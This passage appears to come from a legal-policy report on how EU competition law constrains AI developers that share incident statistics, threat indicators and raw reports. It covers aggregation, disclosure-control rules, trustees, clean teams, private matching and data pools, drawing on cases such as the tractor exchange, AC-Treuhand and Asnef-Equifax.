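Leaving a figure out of a report protects it completely, but rivals sometimes have a good use for it. Every developer would want to know, for example, if the number of accounts blocked for writing malware doubled across the industry last quarter. A firm that would never send competitors its own count may still agree to add it to a total, or to release it once it is too old to matter. The Horizontal Guidelines accept both methods as ways to lower the risk, but neither guarantees that an exchange is lawful. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that the chapter on information exchange, unlike the others, has no safe harbour, so even firms with very small market shares can infringe Article 101 by exchanging information.

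### Aggregated data

Data is aggregated when it is combined so that nobody can trace a figure to one firm with reasonable certainty. In section 6.2.3.2 of the Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission also treats data combined across a range of products as aggregated, especially if the products differ or belong to separate markets. One count covering chatbots, coding tools and access to models therefore reveals less than a count for coding tools alone. Figures for individual firms are riskier because colluding firms can use them to single out a newcomer or a member that has stopped cooperating.

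The European Commission's decision in *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992) shows how far data can be aggregated. Eight manufacturers and importers, with 87 to 88% of the British tractor market, had been exchanging sales data since at least 1975. Their trade association, the Agricultural Engineers Association (AEA), hired a computer bureau to analyse the forms dealers filled in to register new tractors. Each member could look up every other member's exact sales by model and by territory, down to small groups of postcodes. National figures were available daily.

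The Commission objected that this removed what it called hidden competition. A manufacturer that cut its prices in one county would sell more tractors there, and its rivals could see the increase in the next monthly figures and offer discounts in that county alone. Knowing this, few manufacturers would cut prices. The Commission ordered the members to stop exchanging their figures.

The European Commission did not prohibit the exchange of industry totals, even monthly totals for a small area, provided each covered at least ten tractors. Below ten, a member could compare the total with its own sales and work out what a rival had sold. The members argued that they needed individual figures to plan production and develop products. The Commission replied that their own figures and the industry totals were enough for those purposes, and three of the eight members then said they could manage with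 a purely statistical exchange.

AI developers would probably get the same answer. A developer with a third of the industry's users but only 5% of its blocked accounts has reason to suspect that its detection is poor, and it needs only the industry total to make that comparison.

Under the Guidelines, exchanging aggregated data is unlikely to restrict competition unless it takes place between relatively few firms with a large enough share of the market, as in a tight oligopoly. This exception applies directly to AI. The European Commission gives the example of firms in a very tight and stable oligopoly that exchange aggregated price information. If the market price falls below a certain level, they can tell that one of them has undercut the rest, and they can all retaliate without knowing which one.

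Something similar could happen with safeguards. Suppose five developers have an unspoken understanding that their models will refuse nearly all requests to analyse malware, and a shared report gives their average refusal rate. If the average falls from 98% to 84%, they all know that at least one of them has relaxed its rules. A count of attacks is much less useful for detecting such a change, because it depends largely on what criminals do. Developers should therefore be more willing to combine figures about attackers than figures about their own policies, such as refusal rates or the time they spend on safety tests.

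### What a total can give away

Even a combined total of attacks can reveal one firm's figure. In the table, five fictional developers report for each of two months how many accounts they blocked for writing malware, and all five receive the totals.

| Developer | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 10 |
| Q | 55 | 15 |
| R | 60 | 20 |
| S | 145 | 155 |
| T | 300 | 800 |
| Total | 600 | 1,000 |
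| Total minus S's own figure | 455 | 845 |
| How far this exceeds T's figure | 52% | under 6% |

S, the second-largest developer, subtracts its own figure from the total. In May this leaves 455 for the other four developers, so S knows that T blocked at most 455 accounts. T actually blocked 300, so that limit is a poor estimate. In June the same subtraction leaves 845, and T's true figure is 800. If S has a rough idea that the other three developers' figures are small, it can estimate T's figure closely.

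The error in S's estimate is the sum of the three smallest figures, which was 155 in May and 45 in June. No other developer can make as accurate an estimate. P, for example, subtracts its own 10 from June's total and gets 990, which is 24% too high.

S can improve its estimate with information from outside the exchange. If R publishes its May figure in a transparency report, S can subtract that too, and the cap on T falls from 455 to 395. Changes in membership can also reveal a member's figure. If T had joined the exchange only in June, and the others' figures had stayed roughly level, the jump in the total would have revealed T's number to everyone.

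How much this matters under Article 101 depends on what a competitor can infer from the number of accounts T blocked. The number does not disclose T's prices, but a jump from 300 to 800 may mean that T has installed a stricter filter or is gaining users quickly. A competitor that saw the number every month would learn of such changes early.

### Rules from official statistics

National statistical offices have the same problem when they publish business data. A table of factory output by town reveals a factory's output if it is the only one in its town. The offices use several rules to prevent this, and an exchange of AI incident counts could adopt them.

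The simplest rule is to set a minimum number of contributors. With two contributors, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's exactly. With three, two can pool their figures and work out the third's. A minimum of five makes both harder, but it would not have stopped the leak in June, when five developers contributed.

The tractor decision's minimum was weaker still, because it counted tractors rather than suppliers. According to the decision, only two or three suppliers competed in some territories and power classes. If two suppliers sell 50 tractors between them, the one that sold 30 knows that the other sold 20, even though the total is well above the minimum of ten. An AI exchange should therefore base its minimum on the number of contributors.

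Under a dominance rule, the office withholds a total if the largest one or two contributors account for too much of it. With a limit of 85% for the top two, the May total passes at 74% and the June total fails at nearly 96%. A related rule guards directly against S's method by requiring the office to withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's figure to within, say, 10%. The June total fails that test as well.

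If the exchange withholds June's figure but publishes the other eleven months and the annual total, anyone can calculate it by subtraction. To prevent this, the exchange would also have to withhold another month's figure or the annual total.

Ranges and rounding make a number less precise but still show its approximate size. Where EU rules lead competitors to share data, for instance to avoid repeating tests on animals, the European Commission recommends aggregated figures or ranges where possible, and suggests that sharing data less often may also make it less sensitive. If the exchange reported June as "750 to 1,249", S could work out only that T's figure was at most 1,094, which is 37% too high. The range has to be wide, because rounding to the nearest ten would leave S's estimate almost as good as before.

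The last method is to add noise, a random amount that the office adds to or subtracts from the true total before publishing it. If the amount can be up to 200 in either direction, S's subtraction could give any result from 645 to 1,045. The office has to draw the random amount once and reuse it, because if it answered the same question repeatedly with fresh noise, a member could average the answers and get close to the true total.

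All of these rules make the statistics less useful. Noise of up to 200 would hide a real rise from 1,000 attacks to 1,150, and reporting the count as a wide range might hide it too. Detailed tables lose the most information. If an exchange with six members divides its monthly count by type of attack, country and product, many entries will come from only one or two developers, and the exchange would have to withhold them. Quarterly totals for a few broad types of attack are more realistic. Whoever applies the rules also has to see the raw counts, so it should not be a competitor.

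### Historical data

Historical data is too old to reveal how a firm will act now. In section 6.2.3.3 of the Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission explains that the necessary age depends on the market, how often firms negotiate sales, and the age of the information they normally use for business decisions. Data can count as historical if its age is several times the length of the average pricing cycle, or of the average contract if contract length indicates how often firms renegotiate prices. If "several" means three, firms that reset prices every quarter would need to wait nine months before sharing data, and firms with annual contracts would need to wait three years.

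Lawyers often mention one year as the age at which data becomes historic because of two older decisions. One is the tractor case, in which the members of the exchange argued that all their data was historical, since it described sales they had already made. The European Commission disagreed because, when demand is stable or falling, past sales are a good guide to what competitors will do next. It accepted that market information eventually becomes "truly historic", and it allowed the members to exchange each other's figures once a year if the figures were a year old and broken down no further than by region, type of land use and model.

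The second decision is *Wirtschaftsvereinigung Stahl*, published in 1998 and named after the German steel industry's association. The European Commission cites it and the tractor case as decisions that treated data about individual firms as historical once it was more than a year old, and as recent before then.

The tractor industry still aggregates and delays its data. The AEA's *United Kingdom Monthly Tractor Registrations* (2026) gives industry totals up to June 2026, but its table of manufacturers' market shares stops at 2024. A note attributes the one-year delay to competition law requirements. The table also groups smaller manufacturers as "Others". The association has kept the delay even though Britain left the EU after the decision.

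One year is still not a fixed rule. In *Sony* (T-762/15), a cartel case about optical disk drives, suppliers had told each other the results of auctions in which Dell and Hewlett-Packard bought drives. According to the European Commission's summary, the General Court found past auction results highly relevant to competitors, both for monitoring each other and for future contracts.

A companion judgment, the EU General Court's *Sony Optiarc, Inc. v European Commission* (2019), explains why. Dell almost always required suppliers to open an auction at the lowest price from the previous one for the same product. A supplier's opening bid for February, for instance, could be no higher than its January price. Anyone who knew the results of one auction could therefore tell a good deal about the opening bids in the next.

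The Court of Justice of the EU's *Cartel on the market for optical disk drives* (2022) reports that the Court later set both judgments aside on a different ground, that the Commission had not properly explained its finding of several separate infringements on top of the main one. The Court rejected the companies' other arguments and left the fines unchanged. The reasoning about old prices is therefore still instructive, though it has lost some of its formal authority. It shows that an authority will look for a link between the old fact and the next decision, but it concerned prices that were weeks or months old, so it does not show that year-old data is dangerous.

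Data about an AI developer's current model can also indicate what its next one will be like. A new model is usually at least as capable as the one it replaces, so rivals who see an unpublished test score for the current model can infer the minimum to expect from the next, much as Dell's suppliers could infer the maximum price for February from January's. A year's delay removes the problem only if the successor has come out in the meantime.

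Events often show when data has stopped being sensitive better than a fixed period does. A test score for an unreleased model loses most of its sensitivity when the model goes on sale, because anyone can then test it. The running cost of a filter stays sensitive while the developer uses the filter, and a customer's name stays sensitive while rivals might win that customer. An exchange could set a release condition for each of these types of data and keep one year as the default for everything else.

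A developer might argue for a shorter default. Old tractor sales were a good basis for predictions because that market was stagnant, while the AI market changes so quickly that six-month-old figures may reveal little. The argument is reasonable, but the developer would have to prove it, and waiting another six months for a table of statistics would do little harm.

### How quickly indicators go stale

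Delay does far more harm when the data describes live threats. Once defenders clean up the machines that attackers have taken over, the attackers move to others or change their methods. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (Iklody, Wagener and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem, proposes giving each indicator a score that falls over time, and demonstrates the idea on MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat data. For example, a network address might start with 100 points, lose ten a day, and drop off the block list at 50, after five days. Blocking an old address can also do harm, because its new owner may be an innocent customer.

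Phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, are particularly short-lived. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domain names that criminals register for abuse, measures how long a domain stays in use after it appears on a block list. The researchers scheduled the first check five minutes after the listing, then checks at growing intervals for two days and every 12 hours for about a month. They concentrated the checks at the start because, according to earlier research, defenders typically deal with phishing within the first day. The attack may have begun before the listing, however, and some domains may survive much longer than a day.

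*TIBlender* (2026) instead measures how long early information stays ahead of public sources. It describes a system that searches social media for signs of new attacks. Of the 45 software flaws that appeared both in its results and on the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to exploit, the system detected eight before they were listed, by 94 hours on average and 13.4 days at most. It also detected 12 of 51 hacking and ransomware campaigns before a public threat feed did, by about a week on average.

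These figures suggest how long a private exchange has before the same facts become public, in the minority of cases where it is ahead. A one-year delay is about 27 times the longest lead the system achieved on the official list. A warning can still be useful after the facts become public, because it helps anyone who has not yet fixed the flaw.

Some indicators become useful again. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (2023) examines how long defenders should keep an indicator, and models the time between sightings. A firm that deletes an address after a quiet week will miss an attacker who returns the following week. This is a reason to keep old indicators on file, but it doesn't justify sending new ones late.

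This evidence comes from conventional cybersecurity, and AI indicators may behave differently. A hashed prompt could become useless even faster, because an attacker can completely change an ordinary hash by changing one word of the prompt. A pattern in how criminals name their accounts stays useful until they notice it gives them away. Jailbreak methods probably last longest, since each developer has to build its own defence.

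### What can wait

Live alerts cannot rely on aggregation or age to make them safe. To block an attacker, developers need each network address intact, and they need it quickly, because after a year it will probably be useless. The exchange could still merge several developers' lists and remove the senders' names, which makes the source harder to identify. But a live alert must be lawful because of its content, like the edited version of Firm A's report. A reviewer who finds a sensitive line in an alert should cut it, even if the information will be out of date within a year, because rivals will receive it while it is still current.

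Lessons about root causes stay useful much longer. Anyone who builds a hacking test in 2028 will still need the lessons of the 2026 break-ins. But a rule that held back every lesson for a year would have released them too late to help any of the developers affected in 2026.

A developer can solve this by sending root-cause information in two parts. It can share the technical fault and the advice to check for it immediately, since neither reveals its commercial plans. The full account can follow once the repair is complete and the model involved is on sale. By then the developer can explain much more freely how the model behaved and how long the failure went unnoticed, although it should still leave out anything that exposes current costs or priorities.

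Aggregation and delay suit statistics best, because an industry-wide trend is still informative a few months later. An exchange could publish quarterly totals of attacks under the disclosure rules, and release figures for individual developers after a year or not at all. It would do well to publish the totals openly, so that developers outside the exchange are not at a disadvantage. The European Commission considers that aggregated market data from a trade association can benefit both competitors and customers. It also notes that trade associations may collect historical data to inform reviews of public policy, which would cover an annual report on AI incidents for legislators.

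Neither aggregation nor delay works for an urgent warning about what an unreleased model can do. The warning concerns a single developer, so combining it with other data would remove the information that others need, and waiting until the model is on sale could mean the warning comes too late.

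## Trustees and clean teams: who may see the raw reports

An urgent warning about an unreleased model can still reach other developers if someone outside their product teams reads the raw report first. In section 6.2.4.4 of the Horizontal Guidelines, the European Commission encourages firms that want or need to exchange commercially sensitive information to restrict access to it or control its use. It suggests trustees and clean teams as readers.

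A trustee is an independent third party that provides services to the firms. A clean team is a small group inside one firm whose members take no part in its commercial operations and work under strict confidentiality rules. No competitor has the full record of Firm A's Model 5 tests if Firm A sends it to a trustee, whereas sending it to Firm B's clean team gives it to a competitor, though the people who plan and price Firm B's products should never see it.

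EU competition law treats employees as part of their firm, but an independent service provider as a separate undertaking. The law firm Steptoe sets out this distinction in its account of *VM Remonts*, a 2016 judgment on service providers. Firm B has therefore probably received the record even if only its clean team read it. Using a clean team provides evidence that the information never reached anyone at Firm B who could use it commercially, while using a trustee keeps the information out of Firm B altogether.

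The European Commission expects trustees and clean teams to ensure that firms exchange information only on a need-to-know basis and in aggregated form. A trustee cannot aggregate a warning about a single break-in, so passing on an edited version goes beyond the Commission's description. Whether that is lawful depends mainly on whether the edit removes everything commercially sensitive.

### How a trustee handles a report

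The Commission only outlines a trustee's work. The trustee collects information from several firms under non-disclosure agreements, then collates, verifies and aggregates it. Incident reports need a more detailed procedure, and Firm A's report on the criminal group that misused Model 4 can serve as an example.

Each developer first signs a confidentiality agreement with the trustee. The agreement should name the trustee's employees who may open raw reports and forbid them to use the contents for any other client. It should also bar developers from asking who sent a warning and from telling the trustee how to handle a particular report.

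Firm A then submits its report on a standard form over an encrypted connection. The form should have fields for indicators, the attack method, affected products already on sale and completed repairs, but not for release dates, costs or customers. Firms should send only what is necessary, even to a trustee, because the Commission advises them to limit an exchange to what its purpose requires, and because a trustee that holds raw reports from every large developer is an obvious target for hackers.

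Next, the trustee checks the facts. It can buy access to Model 4, try the six-message trick, and find out whether any of the 12 network addresses also serve innocent customers. If two other developers have reported the same addresses, the trustee can merge the three reports, which makes the warning more reliable and the developers that sent them harder to identify.

A security specialist and a competition lawyer should then edit the report. The specialist knows what defenders need, and the lawyer asks what a rival could infer from each line. Even with Firm A's name deleted, a screenshot, an internal code name or the typical wording of Model 4's refusals would identify it, and with so few large developers the timing and scale of the attack might too. If recipients need the product's name, for instance because they use the product, the trustee has to give up on anonymity and cut the commercial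 details more strictly.

All members entitled to the warning should get the same text at the same time. A member with a question should send it to the trustee, which can put it to Firm A without revealing who asked. A phone call between the two engineers would be quicker but could easily reveal everything the editors removed.

Review by two people may take hours, which is too slow during a live attack. The trustee can release network addresses automatically once software has checked their format, because a bare list of addresses cannot include details such as a launch date. The written explanation can follow after review.

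The trustee also needs a log of who sent each report, who opened it, what the editors cut and why, and what went to whom. The log should describe each cut by type, such as "planned release date", or it will become a second copy of the sensitive material. Five years is a sensible minimum for keeping the log, because the basic limitation period for fines for unlawful information exchange under Regulation 1/2003 is five years from the end of the infringement. National periods can be longer. In an investigation, the log will serve as evidence for or against the members, depending on whether they followed the rules.

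The trustee can delete the raw report much sooner, perhaps 90 days after the warning goes out, when members have had time to ask questions. The agreement should fix this period and apply it to backups too. It should also suspend deletion as soon as the trustee learns of an investigation, since destroying documents then would look like obstruction.

### Setting up a clean team

When it defines a clean team, the European Commission cites its 2018 decision on the takeover of PT Portugal by the telecoms group Altice. Altice agreed to buy the company in December 2014, while it still owned two of PT Portugal's competitors, Cabovisão and ONI. Before the Commission cleared the deal in April 2015, PT Portugal gave Altice detailed financial figures and weekly performance data, which the Commission called granular, non-historic and individualised.

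The recipients included Altice's chief executive and its heads of finance, technology and strategy. They had not signed confidentiality agreements, the companies had not set up a clean team, and nothing limited what the executives did with the information. Altice later gave the Commission a note on how to handle information exchanges, but it was dated April 2015, after the executives had visited PT Portugal in February and March.

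Altice infringed the EU's merger rules, not Article 101, by gaining influence over PT Portugal too early. The EU's General Court treated the exchange of sensitive information as supporting evidence for that finding, according to JD Supra. The Court of Justice largely dismissed Altice's appeal in November 2023 but cut one of the two fines to €52.9 million, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. The case therefore doesn't establish what kind of clean team would satisfy Article 101, though it does show which recipients concern the Commission most. At an AI developer, the equivalent people would be the chief executive and the heads of research and product.

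Firm B should name each member of its clean team and have a competition lawyer approve them. The Altice decision describes people outside the "day–to-day commercial operation of the business", while the Horizontal Guidelines refer to people not involved in the firm's commercial operations. The Guidelines' newer wording seems stricter because it omits "day-to-day". It could exclude a senior scientist who never deals with customers but votes on whether a model is ready to launch.

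The team needs to work apart from product and pricing staff. It should have its own storage that managers outside the team cannot open, and its members should not attend launch meetings. Their bonuses should not depend on sales. Each member should sign a personal undertaking to use the information only for defence and to keep it confidential after leaving the team or the company.

A member who leaves the team should also observe a cooling-off period before moving to product or pricing work. The Commission doesn't mention one in section 6.2.4.4, but companies often agree on one in mergers. It should last until the information has lost its commercial value. For AI developers that could mean one year, or until the models the person read about have gone on sale, whichever is later. A cooling-off period is harder to apply to someone who leaves for a rival. California, where several large developers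 are based, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so developers there have to rely mainly on the confidentiality undertaking.

The last rule concerns what may leave the team. Its members should pass on instructions, not the facts behind them, and a lawyer should read each note before it goes to colleagues. If Firm B's clean team received Firm A's raw report, its notes might look like this:

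| Firm A's raw report | What the clean team may tell colleagues |
|---|---|
| Model 5 wrote working attack code in seven of ten trials | Run these ten tasks on every model in development |
| The filter reads each message separately, to save time | Check whether our filter catches requests split across several messages |
| The attackers targeted two named banks and a hospital group | Watch for attacks on banks and hospitals |
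| Model 5 moves from February to April | Nothing |

### Who could serve on a clean team at an AI developer

In a merger, a clean team mostly reads prices, costs and contracts, which a retired executive or an outside accountant can understand. But the people best able to interpret a transcript of an unreleased model breaking into a network often build safeguards, train the next model or run the tests that determine whether a model can launch. An engineer who learns how Firm A's filter works cannot forget it when designing Firm B's, even under a strict confidentiality agreement.

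How serious this is depends on the report. Threat-intelligence staff, who track attackers, can handle indicators and most attack methods, and they seldom have a say in launches. Reports of dangerous abilities are harder to handle because they need model-evaluation specialists, whose own results feed into the launch decision. If one of these specialists knows that Model 5 has slipped to April, it is risky for them to attend Firm B's next launch meeting.

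Firm B could divide the work between two evaluators. One reads Firm A's report and turns it into a set of tests. The other, who has not seen the report, runs the tests on Firm B's models and presents the results at the launch meeting. This requires two experts in each subject, such as biology and hacking, which a large developer can probably afford.

A start-up with 15 employees may have nobody who qualifies for a clean team, because its only security engineer may also write product code and sit next to the person who sets the prices. It could pay an outside specialist to read the raw reports and send it instructions, though a specialist who advises several AI companies might carry secrets between them. Otherwise, it has to rely on the trustee's edited warnings.

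A trustee is therefore the better default for AI developers. An exchange should give members access to raw reports only when an edited warning cannot convey the danger. If raw reports routinely gave better protection, firms too small to staff a clean team would be at a disadvantage, which raises the problem of foreclosure.

### When an intermediary creates liability

Passing information through a third party does not make an exchange lawful. Lawyers call such an arrangement hub-and-spoke, with the third party as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. The European Commission warns that the competitors and the third party may all be liable.

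AC-Treuhand was a Zurich consultancy whose name includes the German word for trusteeship. It collected and processed market data for industry groups, presented statistics and audited the figures at participants' premises, much as a trustee would. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), it also organised and took part in meetings of two cartels of producers of heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. It supplied the producers with sales data, offered to moderate when they disagreed, and encouraged them to compromise. The cartels fixed prices and divided up customers, and the Commission fined AC-Treuhand €174,000 for its role in each cartel.

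AC-Treuhand objected that it didn't sell heat stabilisers and so had no competition of its own to restrict. As Steptoe explains, Advocate General Wahl had similarly argued that a pure facilitator should not be liable if it has no connection to the market and accepts no restriction on its own business. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held that Article 101 can apply to any firm that actively contributes to a restriction of competition, whatever market it works in, because otherwise authorities could not stop such contributions.

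European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) criticises the ruling as unforeseeable because the earlier cases the Court relied on all involved members of cartels. That complaint was reasonable for conduct in the 1990s, but a body that starts collecting AI incident reports now cannot rely on it.

To hold a facilitator liable, an authority must show that the facilitator intended to contribute to the participants' common objectives. It must also show that the facilitator knew what the participants were doing, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. Sitting silently through a meeting at which others make an unlawful agreement can count as taking part.

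Staying out of the AI market therefore does not protect an industry-funded body from liability. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn warns that trade associations and data firms involved in an unlawful exchange could face fines and damages claims. But AC-Treuhand was liable because it knowingly served cartels, and an honest trustee that collects attack reports is in a very different position. The body should still avoid acting as a moderator, as AC-Treuhand did. For example, if two developers each complain that the other's model answers too many dangerous requests, the body should not help them agree on a common level of strictness.

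#### *VM Remonts*: when members answer for the trustee

*VM Remonts* concerned the opposite problem, a client that did not know what its service provider was doing. A Latvian company hired an outside provider to help prepare a bid for a contract. According to the law firm Noerr, the company did not know that two competitors had hired the same provider. The provider used the company's prices to set the first competitor's bid 5% lower and the second's another 5% below that.

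The Court of Justice held that an independent provider's acts do not automatically count as its client's, as the legal news site Lexgo reports. According to Global Compliance News (2016), the client is still liable if it directed or controlled the provider, if it knew of the anti-competitive aim and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen what the provider and the competitors would do and accepted the risk.

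If an independent trustee secretly gives Firm A's launch date to Firm B, Firm A is not liable unless it could have foreseen the leak. After one leak, the next is easier to foresee, so Firm A should insist on a remedy or stop sending reports. But if the members of an industry-funded body instruct the staff who handle reports, an authority could treat a leak as the members' own act.

The facts of *VM Remonts* are also a warning to companies that test models for several developers. A tester that has seen Model 5's scores must not use them to advise Firm B on how capable its next model needs to be.

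#### *Icap*: what the trustee's staff know

Icap was a broker that served banks trading in yen interest-rate derivatives. Banks tried to manipulate the benchmark rates these products depended on, and the Commission fined Icap a total of €14.96 million for facilitating six infringements. In *Icap and Others v Commission* (2017), the EU General Court closely examined what Icap's staff knew.

A single chat from August 2007 was enough to prove that Icap knew of the first infringement. In it, a trader at the bank UBS told an Icap employee that "RBS and UBS are going high" and that a named person at RBS was doing him a favour. A year later the same trader said that RBS would be "low across the board", but the General Court held that this could have been his own forecast. An internal Icap email about the two banks' interest in low rates did not prove knowledge either, because its full text began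 with "I think". The court therefore annulled the finding on the later infringement.

Context can help show what a company could have foreseen. In April 2010, Icap's employee learned that three banks planned to push rates down together. The General Court of the European Union decided that Icap could therefore reasonably have foreseen that a trader's requests for low rates the following month were part of the plan.

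The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release adds that the Commission had overstated how long Icap took part in three of the cartels and not properly explained how it calculated the fine. Competition Policy International reports that the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in July 2019. Icap did not have to pay the fine, but the test for facilitators still applies.

A trustee's staff read more raw material than anyone else in an exchange, so they will struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen what members were doing. If Firm A writes in a report that it will restrict malware analysis "once B does the same", the employee who reads this should take it to the trustee's lawyer, who should stop the report and object in writing. Deleting the sentence and releasing the rest would leave the trustee with knowledge of a possible understanding between two members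 and no record of having opposed it.

### An industry-funded trustee

Meserole (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that the Forum is an "industry-supported non-profit" that works closely with its six member firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American brokers, although a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA.

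Industry funding need not disqualify either body as a trustee. Firms normally pay for a trustee's services, and the Commission's definition requires the trustee to be independent, not unpaid. It matters more who appoints and dismisses the director, who instructs the staff, and whether members can cut funding after an unwelcome decision. Close working ties with members, though good in an industry forum, are worrying in a trustee. A body that wants to act as trustee should have a board with an independent majority and fees fixed for several years, and should keep engineers on loan from members away from raw reports.

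A safer arrangement would leave the Forum to organise meetings and research, and give the raw reports to a separate body under contract. This would add another organisation to pay and another set of computers to defend.

### Meetings and chats

Engineers will still want to talk to each other, and the European Commission recommends precautions for when they do. Before a meeting or call, each firm should check whether the agenda or purpose could lead to an exchange of sensitive information. It may also bring a competition lawyer. Participants should keep to the agenda during the meeting, and someone should circulate accurate minutes promptly afterwards so that any firm that notices a problem can object at once.

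Suppose that, on a call about jailbreaks, an engineer from Firm A mentions that the release of Model 5 has slipped to April. Firm B's engineer should immediately say that Firm B can't discuss release dates, ask to change the subject, and have the objection recorded in the minutes. If the others carry on, Firm B's engineer should leave and make the reason clear to everyone. Dropping off the call quietly is not enough, because the others might blame a bad connection. If there are no shared minutes, Firm B should write its own note of the departure. The trustee's representative should object too, because the trustee is hosting the call and would be in a worse position than a participant if it stayed silent.

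Emergency calls rarely have a detailed agenda, but a standing agenda can cover most of them: what the attack looks like, which released products it affects, how to detect it, and what has stopped it. A lawyer on call for incidents can join late and read the chat.

Private messages are harder to supervise. The Commission accepts that an email to the personal addresses of rivals' employees does not by itself show that they knew its contents. Together with other evidence, the email may justify a presumption that they did. They can rebut that presumption by showing, for instance, that the email never arrived or that they did not read the relevant part. Few engineers could prove that about a group chat they use every day, so an exchange should provide one official channel that keeps records and ask members to hold operational discussions there.

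### Hashing and private matching

Technology can reduce the number of people developers have to trust. The simplest tool is the hash, which lets firms match indicators without showing them. Hashes protect long, unpredictable text fairly well but short or predictable data badly. The older and still common type of network address, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a rival can hash all of them on an ordinary graphics card in seconds and look up every entry on Firm A's list. Email addresses are also vulnerable, because criminals have leaked enormous lists of them that anyone can hash.

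A secret key mixed into each hash stops outsiders from doing this, but not members who hold the key. The trustee can hold it instead, but then members have to trust the trustee with the addresses.

Private matching, which cryptographers call private set intersection, does not require the firms to share a key. One version works because raising a number to two powers in turn gives the same result in either order. Suppose the number 2 stands for a suspicious address on both firms' lists. Firm A's secret power is 3 and Firm B's is 5, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

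1. Firm A computes 2³ and sends 8. Firm B computes 2⁵, which is 32, and sends the remainder, 9.
2. Firm B raises Firm A's 8 to the power of 5, gets a remainder of 16, and sends it back.
3. Firm A raises Firm B's 9 to the power of 3 and also gets 16, so it knows that the address is on both lists.

In practice, the numbers are hundreds of digits long, so neither firm can feasibly work out the other's secret. If an address is on only one list, the results do not match, and the other firm sees only a meaningless number. Firm A could use this method to learn which of its 340 fraudulent accounts have also caused trouble at Firm B, without seeing the rest of Firm B's list.

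The method has weaknesses that better cryptography alone will not fix. A dishonest member can put guesses on its list. If Firm A carelessly entered all its customers, Firm B could enter the email addresses of purchasing managers at 500 large companies and find out which of them buy from Firm A. Members should therefore keep ordinary customers off their lists, and the exchange should limit the number of entries. The basic version also reveals each list's length, which may show how many accounts a firm has blocked. Firms can hide the true length by adding dummy entries.

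Private matching works best on exact copies. An attacker who changes one letter of an email address will escape it, and methods that find near matches usually take more computing and may reveal more information. A match also comes without an explanation, so it cannot replace a report on how an attack works or why a test went wrong.

Automation does not remove the legal risk either, because a shared algorithm can be the hub of an unlawful exchange. The software also cannot verify that an entry is true. If Firm B lists an honest customer by mistake, Firm A may block that customer too, and neither firm will discover the error unless someone looks at the evidence.

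## Data pools: what goes in and who is admitted

With private matching, a developer learns only about attackers already on its own list. To block others before they arrive, it needs to see what its rivals have recorded. A data pool, a shared database that several firms contribute to and draw from, makes this possible. Competition authorities look at what members can see in the pool and which firms the members exclude.

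### Which records members may see

The European Commission's Horizontal Guidelines (section 6.2.4.4) advise that participants in a data pool should in principle have access only to their own information and the final, aggregated information of other participants. They add that a trustee can manage the pool, and that its managers should collect only the information needed for the pool's legitimate purpose.

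Reporting only totals works well for statistics, where the industry total is all a developer needs, but badly for attack indicators. Suppose Firm A has recorded 40 attacks from one network address, and Firm B has recorded 10 from another. If the pool reports only "two addresses, 50 attacks", neither firm learns the address that attacked the other, so neither can block it.

The words "in principle" leave room for exceptions, and the advice appears in the Guidelines' discussion of commercially sensitive information, so it does not obviously apply to records that aren't sensitive. In section 6.2.2.2, the Commission describes an association of financial firms whose members all contribute customer information to a shared database and check it before taking on new customers. Averages would be little help in judging one applicant, yet the Commission concludes that the database does not have the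 object of restricting competition. It may still have that effect, depending on what it contains and who can use it.

An attacker's network address is unlikely to be commercially sensitive, as the Commission's counterfeiting example suggests, but the details recorded with it can be. Compare two entries:

- Address X, reported by Firm A on 14 March, 212 accounts on the coding tool.
- Address X, used for writing malware, last seen on 14 March.

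A member can block an address without knowing which firm reported it, which product was involved or how many accounts used it. If the entry shows these details for Firm A's coding tool, members also learn how heavily criminals use the tool, and perhaps something about how popular it is. Only the trustee should therefore be able to see the contributor's name, the product and the number of accounts. Searches need the same protection. If Firm B looks up a company that has just opened an account, a rival who could see the search would learn that Firm B had won a customer.

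### *Asnef-Equifax*: a register of borrowers

The leading judgment on pools of this kind is the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 23 November 2006* (2006), usually called *Asnef-Equifax*. It concerned a credit register that the company Asnef-Equifax sought permission from the Spanish authorities in 1998 to run. Lenders would record missed payments and bankruptcies in the register, along with ordinary facts such as outstanding loans and collateral. Spain's competition tribunal authorised it for five years, on condition that every financial institution had access on equal terms for a fee and that the register did not disclose its information about lenders.

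Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, challenged the authorisation. It argued that the lenders were exchanging business secrets and would all react to a loan applicant in the same way. A Spanish court agreed, relying partly on the EU judgment that had upheld the ban on the British tractor exchange. Spain's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice how to apply what is now Article 101.

The Court held that such registers do not by their nature have the object of restricting competition. A lender that cannot tell reliable borrowers from risky ones charges all of them more, so better information can make credit cheaper. It can also help customers switch lenders and new lenders enter the market, because a customer's existing lender is no longer the only one that knows the customer's credit history.

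In principle, a register does not restrict competition by effect either, provided that:

- the market is not highly concentrated;
- the system does not allow anyone to identify the lenders;
- the conditions of access and use do not discriminate between financial institutions, in law or in fact.

The Court explained that, under those conditions, a register reduces uncertainty about whether applicants will repay, but not about how the lenders will compete. The existence of a register also does not by itself show that lenders will jointly boycott certain borrowers.

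An AI threat pool would serve a similar purpose. Its members would learn more about their attackers without learning more about each other's prices or launches. A new developer would gain the most, because it has no records of past attackers, while an established rival may have years of them. Members could document that benefit and rely on it if an authority questioned the pool.

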